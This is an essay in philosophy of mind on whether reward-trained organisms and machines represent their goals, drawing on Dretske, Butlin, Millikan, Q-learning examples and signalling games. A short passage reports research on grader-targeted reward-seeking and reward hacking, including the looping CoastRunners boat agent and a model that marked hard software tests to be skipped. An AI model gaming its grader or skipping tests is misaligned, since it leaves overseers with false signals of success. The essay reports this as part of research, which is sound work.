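# Whether reward-seeking systems represent their own purposes: goals, agency and self-models in organisms and machines

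## Three senses of representing a purpose

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, a swimming bacterium ends up where there is more oxygen, a rat in a laboratory box gets food by pressing a lever, and a chess program wins most of its games. All of these systems reliably reach an outcome despite some interference, but they may differ a good deal in what they represent. Perhaps nothing inside the bacterium stands for oxygen-rich water, while something inside the rat stands for the food before the rat touches the lever.

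A system that serves a purpose might represent it in any of three senses, which are easy to run together:

1. The system represents its goal: an internal state stands for the outcome that it pursues.
2. The system represents itself as the cause of an effect: it registers which changes are its own doing.
3. The system represents a goal as its own: it has some state to the effect that this goal is one it has.

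The question is of interest partly for ethical reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* cites several philosophers who are sympathetic to the view that some form of agency is enough to make a being matter morally for its own sake.

### Purpose, function and goal

"Purpose", the loosest of these terms, covers whatever a thing is for, whether or not anything inside the thing represents it. A function is the effect that explains why selection (or learning) kept a trait. For example, animals still have hearts because hearts pump blood. A goal is the outcome towards which behaviour is directed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

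A behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps, and that its function is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, because the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but agrees that function and goal can differ. The plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the response because of something that tends to go along with light.

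Biologists were long wary of the language of purpose. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomy* for the end-directedness of living things, to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Later authors defined the word differently. Ernst Mayr, as Okasha recounts, applied it to processes that have an endpoint and are guided by an evolved program, and used "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal mentally represents what it is trying to get. So for Mayr, most teleonomic behaviour need not involve such a representation.

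### Purpose as feedback

The best-known attempt to define purpose without looking inside the system is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed to study only a system's outputs and how they relate to its inputs. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime engineering work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

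"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague and makes the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the system's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism counts as purposeful, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. The paper calls behaviour controlled by negative feedback "teleological" and classifies it further by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse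 is going to be.

The account explained some things rather well. A machine that overcorrects swings further past its target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. But Rosenblueth and Wiener soon had to reply, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, to the philosopher Richard Taylor, who they said objected to almost everything in the earlier paper.

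The objection that has lasted is that such accounts cannot tell a goal from a resting point. Drop a marble into a bowl and it settles at the bottom. It gets there from many starting places (*plasticity*, in the jargon) and returns after a push (*persistence*), and these were the marks by which followers of the 1943 paper recognised a goal. Nobody thinks that the marble is trying to get anywhere. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and works through a series of repairs, several of which go back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel:

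- Require at least two independent variables to govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band meets the condition, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- Require two independent restoring forces. Put a magnet under a steel pendulum bob and the pendulum has two.
- Require that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. The bowl does that too, since a marble in a shattered bowl no longer rolls back.

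Bedau concludes that adding complexity will never make a system goal-directed and that the missing ingredient is benefit. The same marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if they formed a creature's organ of balance. Okasha reaches a different conclusion by considering a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The fish is still heading for the stream, even though no signal from it can reach the fish. He thinks the best hope for an objective notion of goal-directedness is an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. Without such a common factor, goals may be something that people project onto a varied set of processes.

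### What a represented goal adds

A representation is an internal state that can be wrong about something and that the system uses. Tree rings track a tree's age, but they are not representations because the tree does not use them. It is harder to say what makes a state capable of error, and theories of content disagree about it. Barandiaran and Rama note in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that most work in one leading family of these theories appeals to what evolution selected the state to do.

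A *descriptive* representation stands for how things are, and it is false when things are otherwise. A represented goal is *directive*, which means it stands for something to be brought about. When the world doesn't match it, the goal is unfulfilled rather than false, and the system still has something to do.

Here, behaviour is *outcome-directed* if it reliably brings about an outcome, whatever the mechanism inside, and *goal-directed* only if it does so by means of an internal representation of that outcome. Many authors use "goal-directed" for both. Dung counts every living thing as goal-directed in a minimal sense, even bacteria that avoid noxious stimuli. Dung also counts a chess program, because people can predict its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, but not a pocket calculator, because supposing that it wants correct answers doesn't improve predictions.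 None of these classifications depends on what is inside the system, so they all concern outcome-directedness as defined here.

Elaborate behaviour does not reliably show which of the two is present. *Portia* spiders appear to survey the terrain carefully before taking long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha reports experiments in which the spider turned out to be following a rule of thumb, steering at each moment by whether there were horizontal lines in its field of view. A similar doubt applies to animal wants in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an argument by the philosopher Kim Sterelny that drives can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do, and a drive need not have any representational content.

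### Reward, policy and value

*Reward* is a signal that strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to act so that total reward over time is high. It produces a *policy*, a rule that determines the system's action in each situation, though a policy can also be built in from the start. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward expected from it, so an action that brings no reward now can still have a high value.

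There are two broad ways to choose. A *model-free* system looks up a stored value for each action, or simply has a habit. A *model-based* system works out what each action would lead to. In the simplest case it computes

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, $V(o)$ is what that outcome is worth, and $Q(a)$ is the resulting value of the action. To take invented numbers, suppose that half of all lever presses deliver a pellet, that a pellet is worth 10 and that getting nothing is worth 0. Pressing is then worth 5. Now let the pellet make the rat ill, so that its worth drops to −4. A rat that does the sum gets −2 and stops pressing. A rat with a stored 5 for "press" carries on until further presses, and their consequences, wear the number down.

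Dung distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control by what the system represents. In habitual control, the system learns which actions are rewarded in which situations but does not explicitly represent the valuable states those actions might bring about. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, warn against making this distinction too sharp, since even a habit needs some model of the world to classify situations.

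### One rat, three senses

The pellet example follows a real procedure. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, separately pair the food with a treatment that causes nausea, and then return the rat to the lever. Rats can hold back the trained response. Verschure and colleagues treat this as the mark of goal-directed action, which they say requires an animal to know what its actions bring about in the present situation and to use internal representations of desired outcomes to select its actions.

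What follows is a thought experiment that adds capacities to such a rat one at a time.

A rat that presses a lever only out of habit reliably gets food, and the pressing serves the purpose of feeding it. But no state in the rat represents the pellet, so it keeps pressing even after the pellet is spoiled.

If the rat has a state that stands for the pellet, and a link from "lever down" to "pellet comes", it stops pressing when the pellet goes bad, so it represents its goal. It may still not represent itself as the cause. For example, a hidden motor might sometimes lower the lever and make a pellet drop. If the rat registers these events exactly as it registers its own presses, it represents the outcome and the link, but not which lever movements it made itself.

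With that marker added, perhaps using an internal copy of the command that moved the paw, the rat can distinguish its own effects from the motor's. It can still represent the pellet as something to get without representing that getting it is its own goal. A rat that did represent this could, for example, represent that it is after the food while its cage-mate is after the water. To do so, it would have to represent whose goal each one is, as well as the goals themselves.

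A system can satisfy a later sense without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a creature of pure habit could tell its own movements from outside pushes without representing any goal.

Representing a goal as one's own also comes in weaker and stronger forms, from being aware that one has the goal to identifying with it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons have *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have and to be moved by, and that a person identifies with a desire when they want to be moved by it. An addict may be fully aware of a craving but not want to be moved by it.

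Verschure and colleagues build a related separation into their model of the mammalian brain, whose top layer contains both a task-model and a self-model. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own body, actions, states or goals, which it uses to control what it does. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs one to keep its actions from undermining one another.

### Given and tuned

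Any of these representations might be *given*, meaning fixed before the individual has any experience, or *tuned*, meaning set or corrected by experience. Verschure and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their model starts with predefined reflexes that serve bodily needs, then adds a layer of responses to sights and sounds that the animal adjusts during its lifetime. In a trained program, the designer's reward rule is given and the policy that training produces is tuned.

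Natural selection also adjusts given designs according to their results, but it works over generations by changing which individuals exist, whereas tuning changes one individual. Most cases are mixed. For example, an animal may have an inborn taste for sweetness but have to learn which fruits are sweet. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin, give learning a special role in making a system an agent or in giving it goals.

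### Two uses of "reward-seeking"

In the broad sense, a *reward-seeking system* is one that reward has shaped so that it tends to obtain reward. The term implies nothing about what the system represents, so it applies both to the rat that acts from habit and to the one that calculates.

Recent AI research uses "reward-seeking" more narrowly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Earning high reward is not enough. Their example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. That agent is reward-seeking in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because it had no notion of being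 scored. They add that the boundary is not sharp, since awareness of one's situation comes in degrees.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker has a more specific motive, which is to get high reward on the current episode. Reward hacking differs from both, because a model can do it out of narrow habit, without reasoning about how it is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' work, describes a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests to be skipped.

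*Grader-targeted* is a less confusing name for behaviour guided by a model's beliefs about its grader, and it leaves "reward-seeking" free for the broad use.

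## How a history of reward can give a system goals

A rat that presses a lever out of habit gets fed whether or not it has an internal representation of food. It still seems natural to call a press that brings no pellet a failure, whereas a marble rolling in a bowl can't fail at anything. One explanation is that the rat's habit exists because earlier presses led to food, and perhaps that history is enough to give the pressing a goal.

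### Dretske's three conditions

Fred Dretske gave this idea an influential form in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He held that an action is behaviour that thought governs, and he tried to say when this happens without assuming any thoughts at the start. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses the account into three conditions. With C for an internal state, F for a feature of the world and M for a movement or other output, they are:

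1. C correlates with F.
2. The system learns to produce M when it is in C.
3. It learns this partly because C correlates with F.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things as it explores, and its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Red pellets taste good, so that state gradually comes to cause pecking. If the state had not coincided with red pellets, pecking while in it would not have been rewarded, and the link would not have formed. Dretske thinks the bird now uses the state as an indicator of red pellets. The state therefore represents that a red pellet is there, which makes it a simple sort of belief, and the pecking it causes is an action.

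The third condition matters most to the philosophical argument. Physiology can presumably explain every movement of the bird's neck, which seems to leave nothing for a belief to explain. Dretske answers that a movement has two kinds of cause. A *triggering* cause sets the process off, and a *structuring* cause explains why the system is wired so that this trigger leads to that result. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, a pellet triggers the bird's peck, but the bird is wired to respond this way because the visual state indicated pellets in the past.

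The first condition is easy to satisfy because almost anything indicates something. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives the example of a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates vigorous growth in the tree's fifth year and, if the tree lived somewhere dry, heavy rain that year. Lockery and Stich also compared the second and third conditions with what neuroscientists then knew about conditioning. Little was known about how animals learn from the results of their own actions, but the account fitted the known mechanisms of simpler learning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another. Their objection was that the account made a poor model of human thought.

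Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that a belief can't get its content by coming to cause one type of movement, because the same belief can lead to many. Somebody who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Ludwig's deeper objection is that, on Dretske's account, an internal state C represents a condition F only after C has come to cause a movement M, so the fact that C represents F can't explain why C causes M. The earlier correlation between C and F explains it instead.

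The timing objection seems hard to answer if the aim is to show that the content of beliefs causes behaviour. But the claim that matters for goals is only that the link between C and M exists because of what M led to. Ludwig's argument doesn't challenge this weaker claim.

### Why learning should count

Dennett's *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) challenges the second condition. As Butlin reports the criticism, it is unclear why learning has to connect the internal state to the behaviour when evolution or a designer could do so.

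A quick argument for requiring learning is that otherwise too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season and help to cause the change. Few people would say that thought governs either. Butlin calls this argument unsatisfying, which seems right, because it shows that the learning requirement classifies these cases as we would expect, but not why learning should matter.

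There is a better reason for thermostats. An engineer connected the metal strip to the heating because the strip's curvature tracks temperature, so this is a structuring explanation of the right kind. But Lockery and Stich point out that a person did the structuring, and that person's beliefs and goals remain unexplained. Dretske thought that an account of the mind should not include other minds among its ingredients. In an essay quoted at length in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he compares such an account to a recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient.

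That reason does not apply to the plant, because natural selection has no beliefs. The best remaining reply is probably that selection and learning explain different things. The correlation between the bird's visual state and red pellets explains why *this bird's* state came to cause pecking. In the plant's case, the correlation held in its ancestors and explains why plants with that wiring exist today. What this plant's own state indicated never changed its wiring.

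This difference is real, but it is less clear that it separates acting from merely responding. On this view, a spider that hunted entirely by inborn rules would never act, however well it hunted. Dung holds that learning raises a system's autonomy by degrees, because the more its behaviour depends on what it has learned, the less its designer or its inheritance controls that behaviour. That handles mixed cases better than a sharp line does. Butlin mentions a similar idea about autonomy but mostly grants Dretske the point, because his own objection is different.

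### A classifier that meets the conditions

The objection is that too many systems meet Dretske's conditions, even with the learning requirement. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to each category, and then the training program supplied the correct label and adjusted the network's weights to make that label more likely next time. This is *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies what each output should have been.

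AlexNet seems to meet all three conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas. The network learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learned this because of the correlation. But Butlin says AlexNet does not pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

Butlin's repair depends on what an output makes available later. AlexNet's answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's output affects its next input. The reward the learner receives doesn't show which output would have been correct. To do well over a whole *episode*, a run of interaction with its environment, it may have to choose an action for where it leads, even though the action brings no immediate reward. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*.

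On the resulting "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs lead from one input to the next and functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

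### How credit passes back

*Temporal-difference learning*, a common family of model-free methods, shows how a system can acquire this sensitivity without planning. In the version called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it computes an error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that just arrived, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less. The error compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, which includes an actual reward and the system's view of its new situation. The system then moves the old estimate part of the way:

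$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a system starts in a corridor. Walking down it brings no reward but leads to a door, and opening the door brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with all estimates starting at 0.

On the first pass, the system walks on and learns nothing, because the reward is 0 and opening the door still has a value of 0. Then it opens the door. The error is $10 + 0 - 0 = 10$, so the value of opening rises to 5. On the second pass, walking on still brings no reward, but it now leads to a state where the best action has a value of 5. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the value of walking on rises to 2.25.

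The corridor now contains a crumb, which is worth 4 and ends the episode if the system takes it. If the system takes the crumb once for every time it goes through the door, the estimates change as follows.

| After pass | Opening the door | Walking on | Taking the crumb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| In the long run | 10 | 9 | 4 |

After two passes the system still prefers the crumb. After three, it prefers to walk on because of what that leads to, although walking on has never itself produced any reward. Nobody told it that walking on was the right answer. AlexNet's learning rule has no term corresponding to $\gamma Q(s',a')$, so credit could not pass back in this way even if the network's answers did affect which images came next.

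Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen and its rewards were changes in the score.

### Which systems pass

On the instrumental view, some systems from the same field don't count as agents. In a *bandit* problem, a program learns which of several options yields the most reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces, so it has no later effects to exploit. A planning program whose whole model comes from a programmer can exploit later effects, but it hasn't learned to do so.

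A harder case is a network trained by supervised learning to copy what a trained reinforcement learner does in every state. The two would behave alike, but Butlin counts only the reinforcement learner as an agent. Instrumental value helps explain where the copy's training data came from, but the copy's own learning process was not sensitive to it. Butlin still counts a reinforcement learner as an agent after engineers freeze its weights and it can no longer learn, because the process that trained it was sensitive to instrumental value.

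On this view, much about agency depends on history. Ludwig asks us to imagine discovering that somebody had existed for exactly five minutes. We would surely still explain what they did by their reasons. Butlin, however, accepts that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to accept if "agent" means anything that acts for reasons. It is easier to accept if the claim is only that nothing has yet set a standard for the replica's behaviour, which is closer to what the theory requires.

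The type of training matters for whether language models have goals. Butlin argued in 2022 that models trained only to predict the next word of existing text are not agents, because their predictions in training never affect what text comes next. Dung accepts that such models have the goal of predicting text accurately, but only in the sense that this description helps people predict what the models will do. Models trained further by reinforcement learning seem able to meet Butlin's two conditions if their earlier words or actions become part of their later input and reward depends on how the whole sequence turns out.

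### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

A Q-learner looks up stored values, but other reinforcement learners look ahead. One that Butlin describes, R-Max, learns one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It then works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest expected reward.

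Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, claims that systems which search forward through a model in this way can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. As Dung presents the argument, these systems represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be. Those facts count in favour of some actions, given the system's goals, and the system acts on those facts.

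Dung objects that this establishes only goal-directed control. Philosophers have often thought that acting for reasons requires more, including beliefs that the system can combine flexibly and an ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Without some such requirement, the brain's unconscious calculations about how to move an arm might count as intentional action. This is a fair objection to the phrase "acting for reasons", but it doesn't affect the more basic point that R-Max's choice depends on internal states that stand for outcomes, while a simple Q-learner's does not.

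Other writers use different criteria. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, which would apparently rule out a system that only looks up stored values. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such a system can still have a form of intentionality. People think both quickly and deliberately, so it has rarely mattered which kind of thinking intent requires, but it matters for a machine that does only the quick kind.

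### A standard of success without a representation

Butlin's account of goals builds on the idea of function. Training keeps some of AlexNet's weights and changes others because of their effects, so the weights have functions. Reinforcement learning also provides a standard by which the behaviour of the whole system can go well or badly, because a sequence of its outputs is explained by what they contribute to reward over an episode.

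This is a real result. It separates the rat from the marble, and the standard comes from the system's own history, not from an observer who finds it convenient to describe the system as trying to do something. (It is a further question whether reward itself is what such a system aims at. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that it usually isn't.)

But a system need not represent a standard that applies to it. Butlin says that the account does not describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or to behave in a goal-directed rather than habitual way. The habitual rat has a goal in Butlin's sense even as it keeps pressing for spoiled pellets.

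One of Butlin's examples is *Monte Carlo control*, in which a system runs through many complete episodes, records how much reward followed each action in each state, averages the results and then favours the actions with higher averages. The system never has to represent which state an action leads to, but Butlin counts it as an agent because where an action leads still affects the averages. The ready-made planner, by contrast, uses a model of outcomes and their rewards, but has no goal by Butlin's standard because it never learned.

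Dretske's bird example also doesn't show how a history of reward produces a representation of a goal. The bird's visual state is a descriptive representation, which stands for the presence of a red pellet. The example offers much less on the directive side, where a state would stand for the result the bird is after. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with the tendency to form links between internal states and movements when those movements produce that result. But a tendency to learn from tasty pellets is not a state that stands for eating one. Some theories of representation use the same sort of history to explain what a state stands for, but they apply only if the system already has a suitable state.

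### Goals from self-maintenance

A rival view holds that goals come from what a system must do to keep existing. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency: a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively regulate its interaction with them, and do so according to norms that arise from its own organisation.

They test the conditions on several cases. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they don't follow any norm of the person's. A kitten needs to keep warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is doing the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions. It is a network of chemical processes that depend on one another to continue, and its swimming helps to keep them going. Some circumstances are therefore good or bad for the bacterium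 itself, whatever an observer thinks.

The two views disagree about simple organisms and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent whether or not it learns. DQN learns a great deal but does nothing to maintain itself, and its engineers chose the score as its reward. The most attractive feature of the self-maintenance view is its clear answer to whose standard a system is meeting. Butlin could reply that no animal chooses what rewards it either, because evolution largely settled that.

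Neither view requires the system to represent its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a bacterium climbing a chemical gradient registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling over time, and has no access to its own movement through space.

The best objection to the self-maintenance view is that many goals have nothing to do with staying alive, and some are fatal. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so swimming upstream leads to the end of the processes that, on this view, give the salmon's behaviour a norm. The swimming makes sense because it contributes to reproduction, and that explanation depends on selection history rather than the fish's survival.

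Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate part of this, saying that norms can also come from other self-sustaining patterns, including habits and social practices, and that agency does not strictly require life. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the approach from protocells to human beings. But the extension weakens the link between self-maintenance and goals. A smoker's habit sustains itself, and it needs more cigarettes to continue. If that is enough to set a norm, then a smoker who is trying to quit will violate that norm if they succeed, and the theory needs another way to determine whether smoking or quitting is the smoker's own goal.

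## What makes an internal state stand for a goal

The habitual rat's history of reward sets a standard by which its presses can succeed or fail, but nothing in the rat has to stand for the pellet. If a neuroscientist found a promising candidate for a state that does, such as a pattern of firing just before each press, we would still need a theory to explain why that pattern would stand for the pellet rather than for the lever or nothing at all, and why it would stand for the pellet as something to get.

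In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list can either guide a shopper or record what the shopper has already bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a guide, and in the list when it is a record. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) uses this example to distinguish directive from descriptive representations. The words on the two lists may be identical, so the difference must come from how somebody uses them. A rat has no person inside it to use its internal states, so a theory has to explain how they are used without assuming one.

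### Content from function

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain what a state stands for by the functions that the mechanisms producing and using it have acquired through selection or learning. The theories appeal largely because they allow for error, since anything with a function can fail to perform it. Millikan calls these functions *proper functions*, and a mechanism need not perform its own very often. The eyeblink reflex, for example, fires needlessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

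On this approach, a descriptive state is correct when the world is as its users need it to be. If you believe there is an umbrella in the closet, the belief will help you stay dry in the normal way only if the umbrella is there. A directive state, such as a desire, is satisfied when its users bring about the result for which selection or learning preserved it. Most desires may also go unfulfilled, and nobody can fulfil the desire to square the circle, but on Millikan's view people have the capacity for desire because acting on desires has been useful often enough.

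The "users" are usually other parts of the same animal, but the idea is easiest to see when they are other animals. Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, holds that these responses determine what the calls represent. On his view, a call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive. An eagle alarm triggered by a falling leaf is still about eagles, and therefore false, because the trigger doesn't determine what the call represents.

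Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a larger role to the processing between input and output. The account starts with an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Producing that outcome must also have contributed to evolutionary success, been reinforced by feedback, or helped the individual organism survive. For artefacts, a designer's intention is enough. Internal states then get their content from the correlations that most directly explain how the system produces the outcome.

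When a rat sets off from location L in a maze and finds food, learning reinforces the whole routine. Certain cells in its brain fire when it is at L. Their firing also correlates with a small black dot on the floor there and with a particular arrangement of visible landmarks. But the route led to food because the rat started from L, not because of the dot, so the firing represents that the rat is at L. For a directive state, the relevant correlation is with the outcome the system goes on to produce.

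According to these theories, to represent the pellet as a goal, Dretske's pecking bird would need more than its descriptive state: it would need a state whose function is to get the rest of the bird to obtain a pellet.

### Describing and directing at once

Some states seem both to describe the world and to direct behavior. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. Selection presumably kept the call because it brings chicks to food, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". It has that effect in the normal way only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan calls such a state a *pushmi-pullyu representation*, after the Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

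Millikan argues that this is simpler than either a description or an instruction, rather than the two joined together. An animal can't use a pure description or a pure goal on its own. It has to combine facts with goals through practical inference, going from "I want food" and "there is food over there" to "go over there". The chick doesn't need to do this, because the call leads straight to running. Only an animal that can make such inferences benefits from storing facts it has no present use for, or from representing goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. Representing goals separately from facts is therefore a further achievement, and Millikan expects that it evolved later.

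Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that this claim fits badly with the rest of the theory, which seems to imply that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu. The problem may arise because even a belief has users whose behaviour it helps to direct, and even a desire succeeds only under certain conditions. If Artiga is right, working out a state's functions will not show whether an animal has separate goals. One would have to look at whether the animal can combine the same fact with different goals and the same goal with different facts.

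The separation between descriptions and goals may also come in stages. Shea's chapter *Descriptive and Directive Representation* lists four: having separate states for each, keeping track of whether a goal has been reached, using the same internal state sometimes as a description and sometimes as a goal, and setting priorities among goals. A system can have the first without the other three.

The chapter's evidence for the third stage is an experiment in which rats saw a light come on together with food. They later learned actions that turned the light on, even though it no longer came with food. Shea thinks this strongly suggests that a state representing the light had become a directive to turn the light on. That conclusion seems too quick, because some temporal-difference learners would do the same without one. In those learners, reaching a situation with a high stored value is enough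 to strengthen the action that led there.

### Bacteria and bees

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in roughly straight runs, interrupted by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Receptors on its surface bind certain chemicals, and the cell in effect compares their current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. When the concentration falls, an active form of the protein CheY builds up and makes the cell's motors reverse, which causes a tumble. When it rises, there is less active CheY and the run lasts longer. The bacterium therefore drifts towards higher concentrations, a process called *chemotaxis*.

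A rise in active CheY is a good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes a situation and directs a response. The bacterium's motor uses the signal, and selection explains the arrangement. The descriptive content would be something like "things are getting worse", and the directive content something like "change direction". Neither is about food-rich water, where the bacterium ends up.

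The bacterium may not even represent an instruction. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a state which shapes behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex that produces grasping meets this condition, because it can do so with different fingers and from different starting positions. So does a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which might lead them to the shop or to a neighbour's door. The heart does not meet this condition, because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting. Nor does a nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract. By the same test, active CheY looks like a mere trigger, since it can only make the motors reverse.

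A returning honeybee forager's dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar, and Millikan holds that it stands for both where the nectar is and where to go. The dance passes Ward's test because reaching the same place takes different movements in different winds. Some evidence suggests that the dance first leads the watching bee to mark the place on a mental map. But Millikan points out that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu.

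A goal can be separate from any particular movement without being separate from the representation of facts. In the bee, one state can guide many different flights, but the bee may be unable to register where the nectar is without thereby having a reason to go there.

Ward acknowledges a weakness in the test. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as two behaviours, the heart passes after all. Ward suggests that either the explanatory context or the state's user could determine which behaviours count as different. Under the first suggestion, whether something is a representation depends partly on researchers' purposes. The second may only raise the same problem about the user.

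### A game with two readings

The simplest mathematical model of meaning has the same double character. It comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which starts from cases such as Paul Revere's lanterns, where one lantern meant "by land" and two meant "by sea" (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, 2020). Brian Skyrms and others later showed that evolution or simple learning could produce such a code without anyone agreeing to it.

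Two states of the world, A and B, are equally likely. A sender sees the state and sends signal 1 or signal 2. A receiver sees only the signal and does act A or act B. Both get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. The sender and the receiver each have four possible policies, and these are their average payoffs:

| Sender's policy | A on 1, B on 2 | B on 1, A on 2 | Always A | Always B |
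|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in A, 2 in B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 in A, 1 in B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations succeed every time, and Lewis called these *signalling systems*. Which one a pair ends up with is arbitrary.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes one way a sender and receiver could learn such a system. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for acts. Each draws a ball, does what it indicates and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

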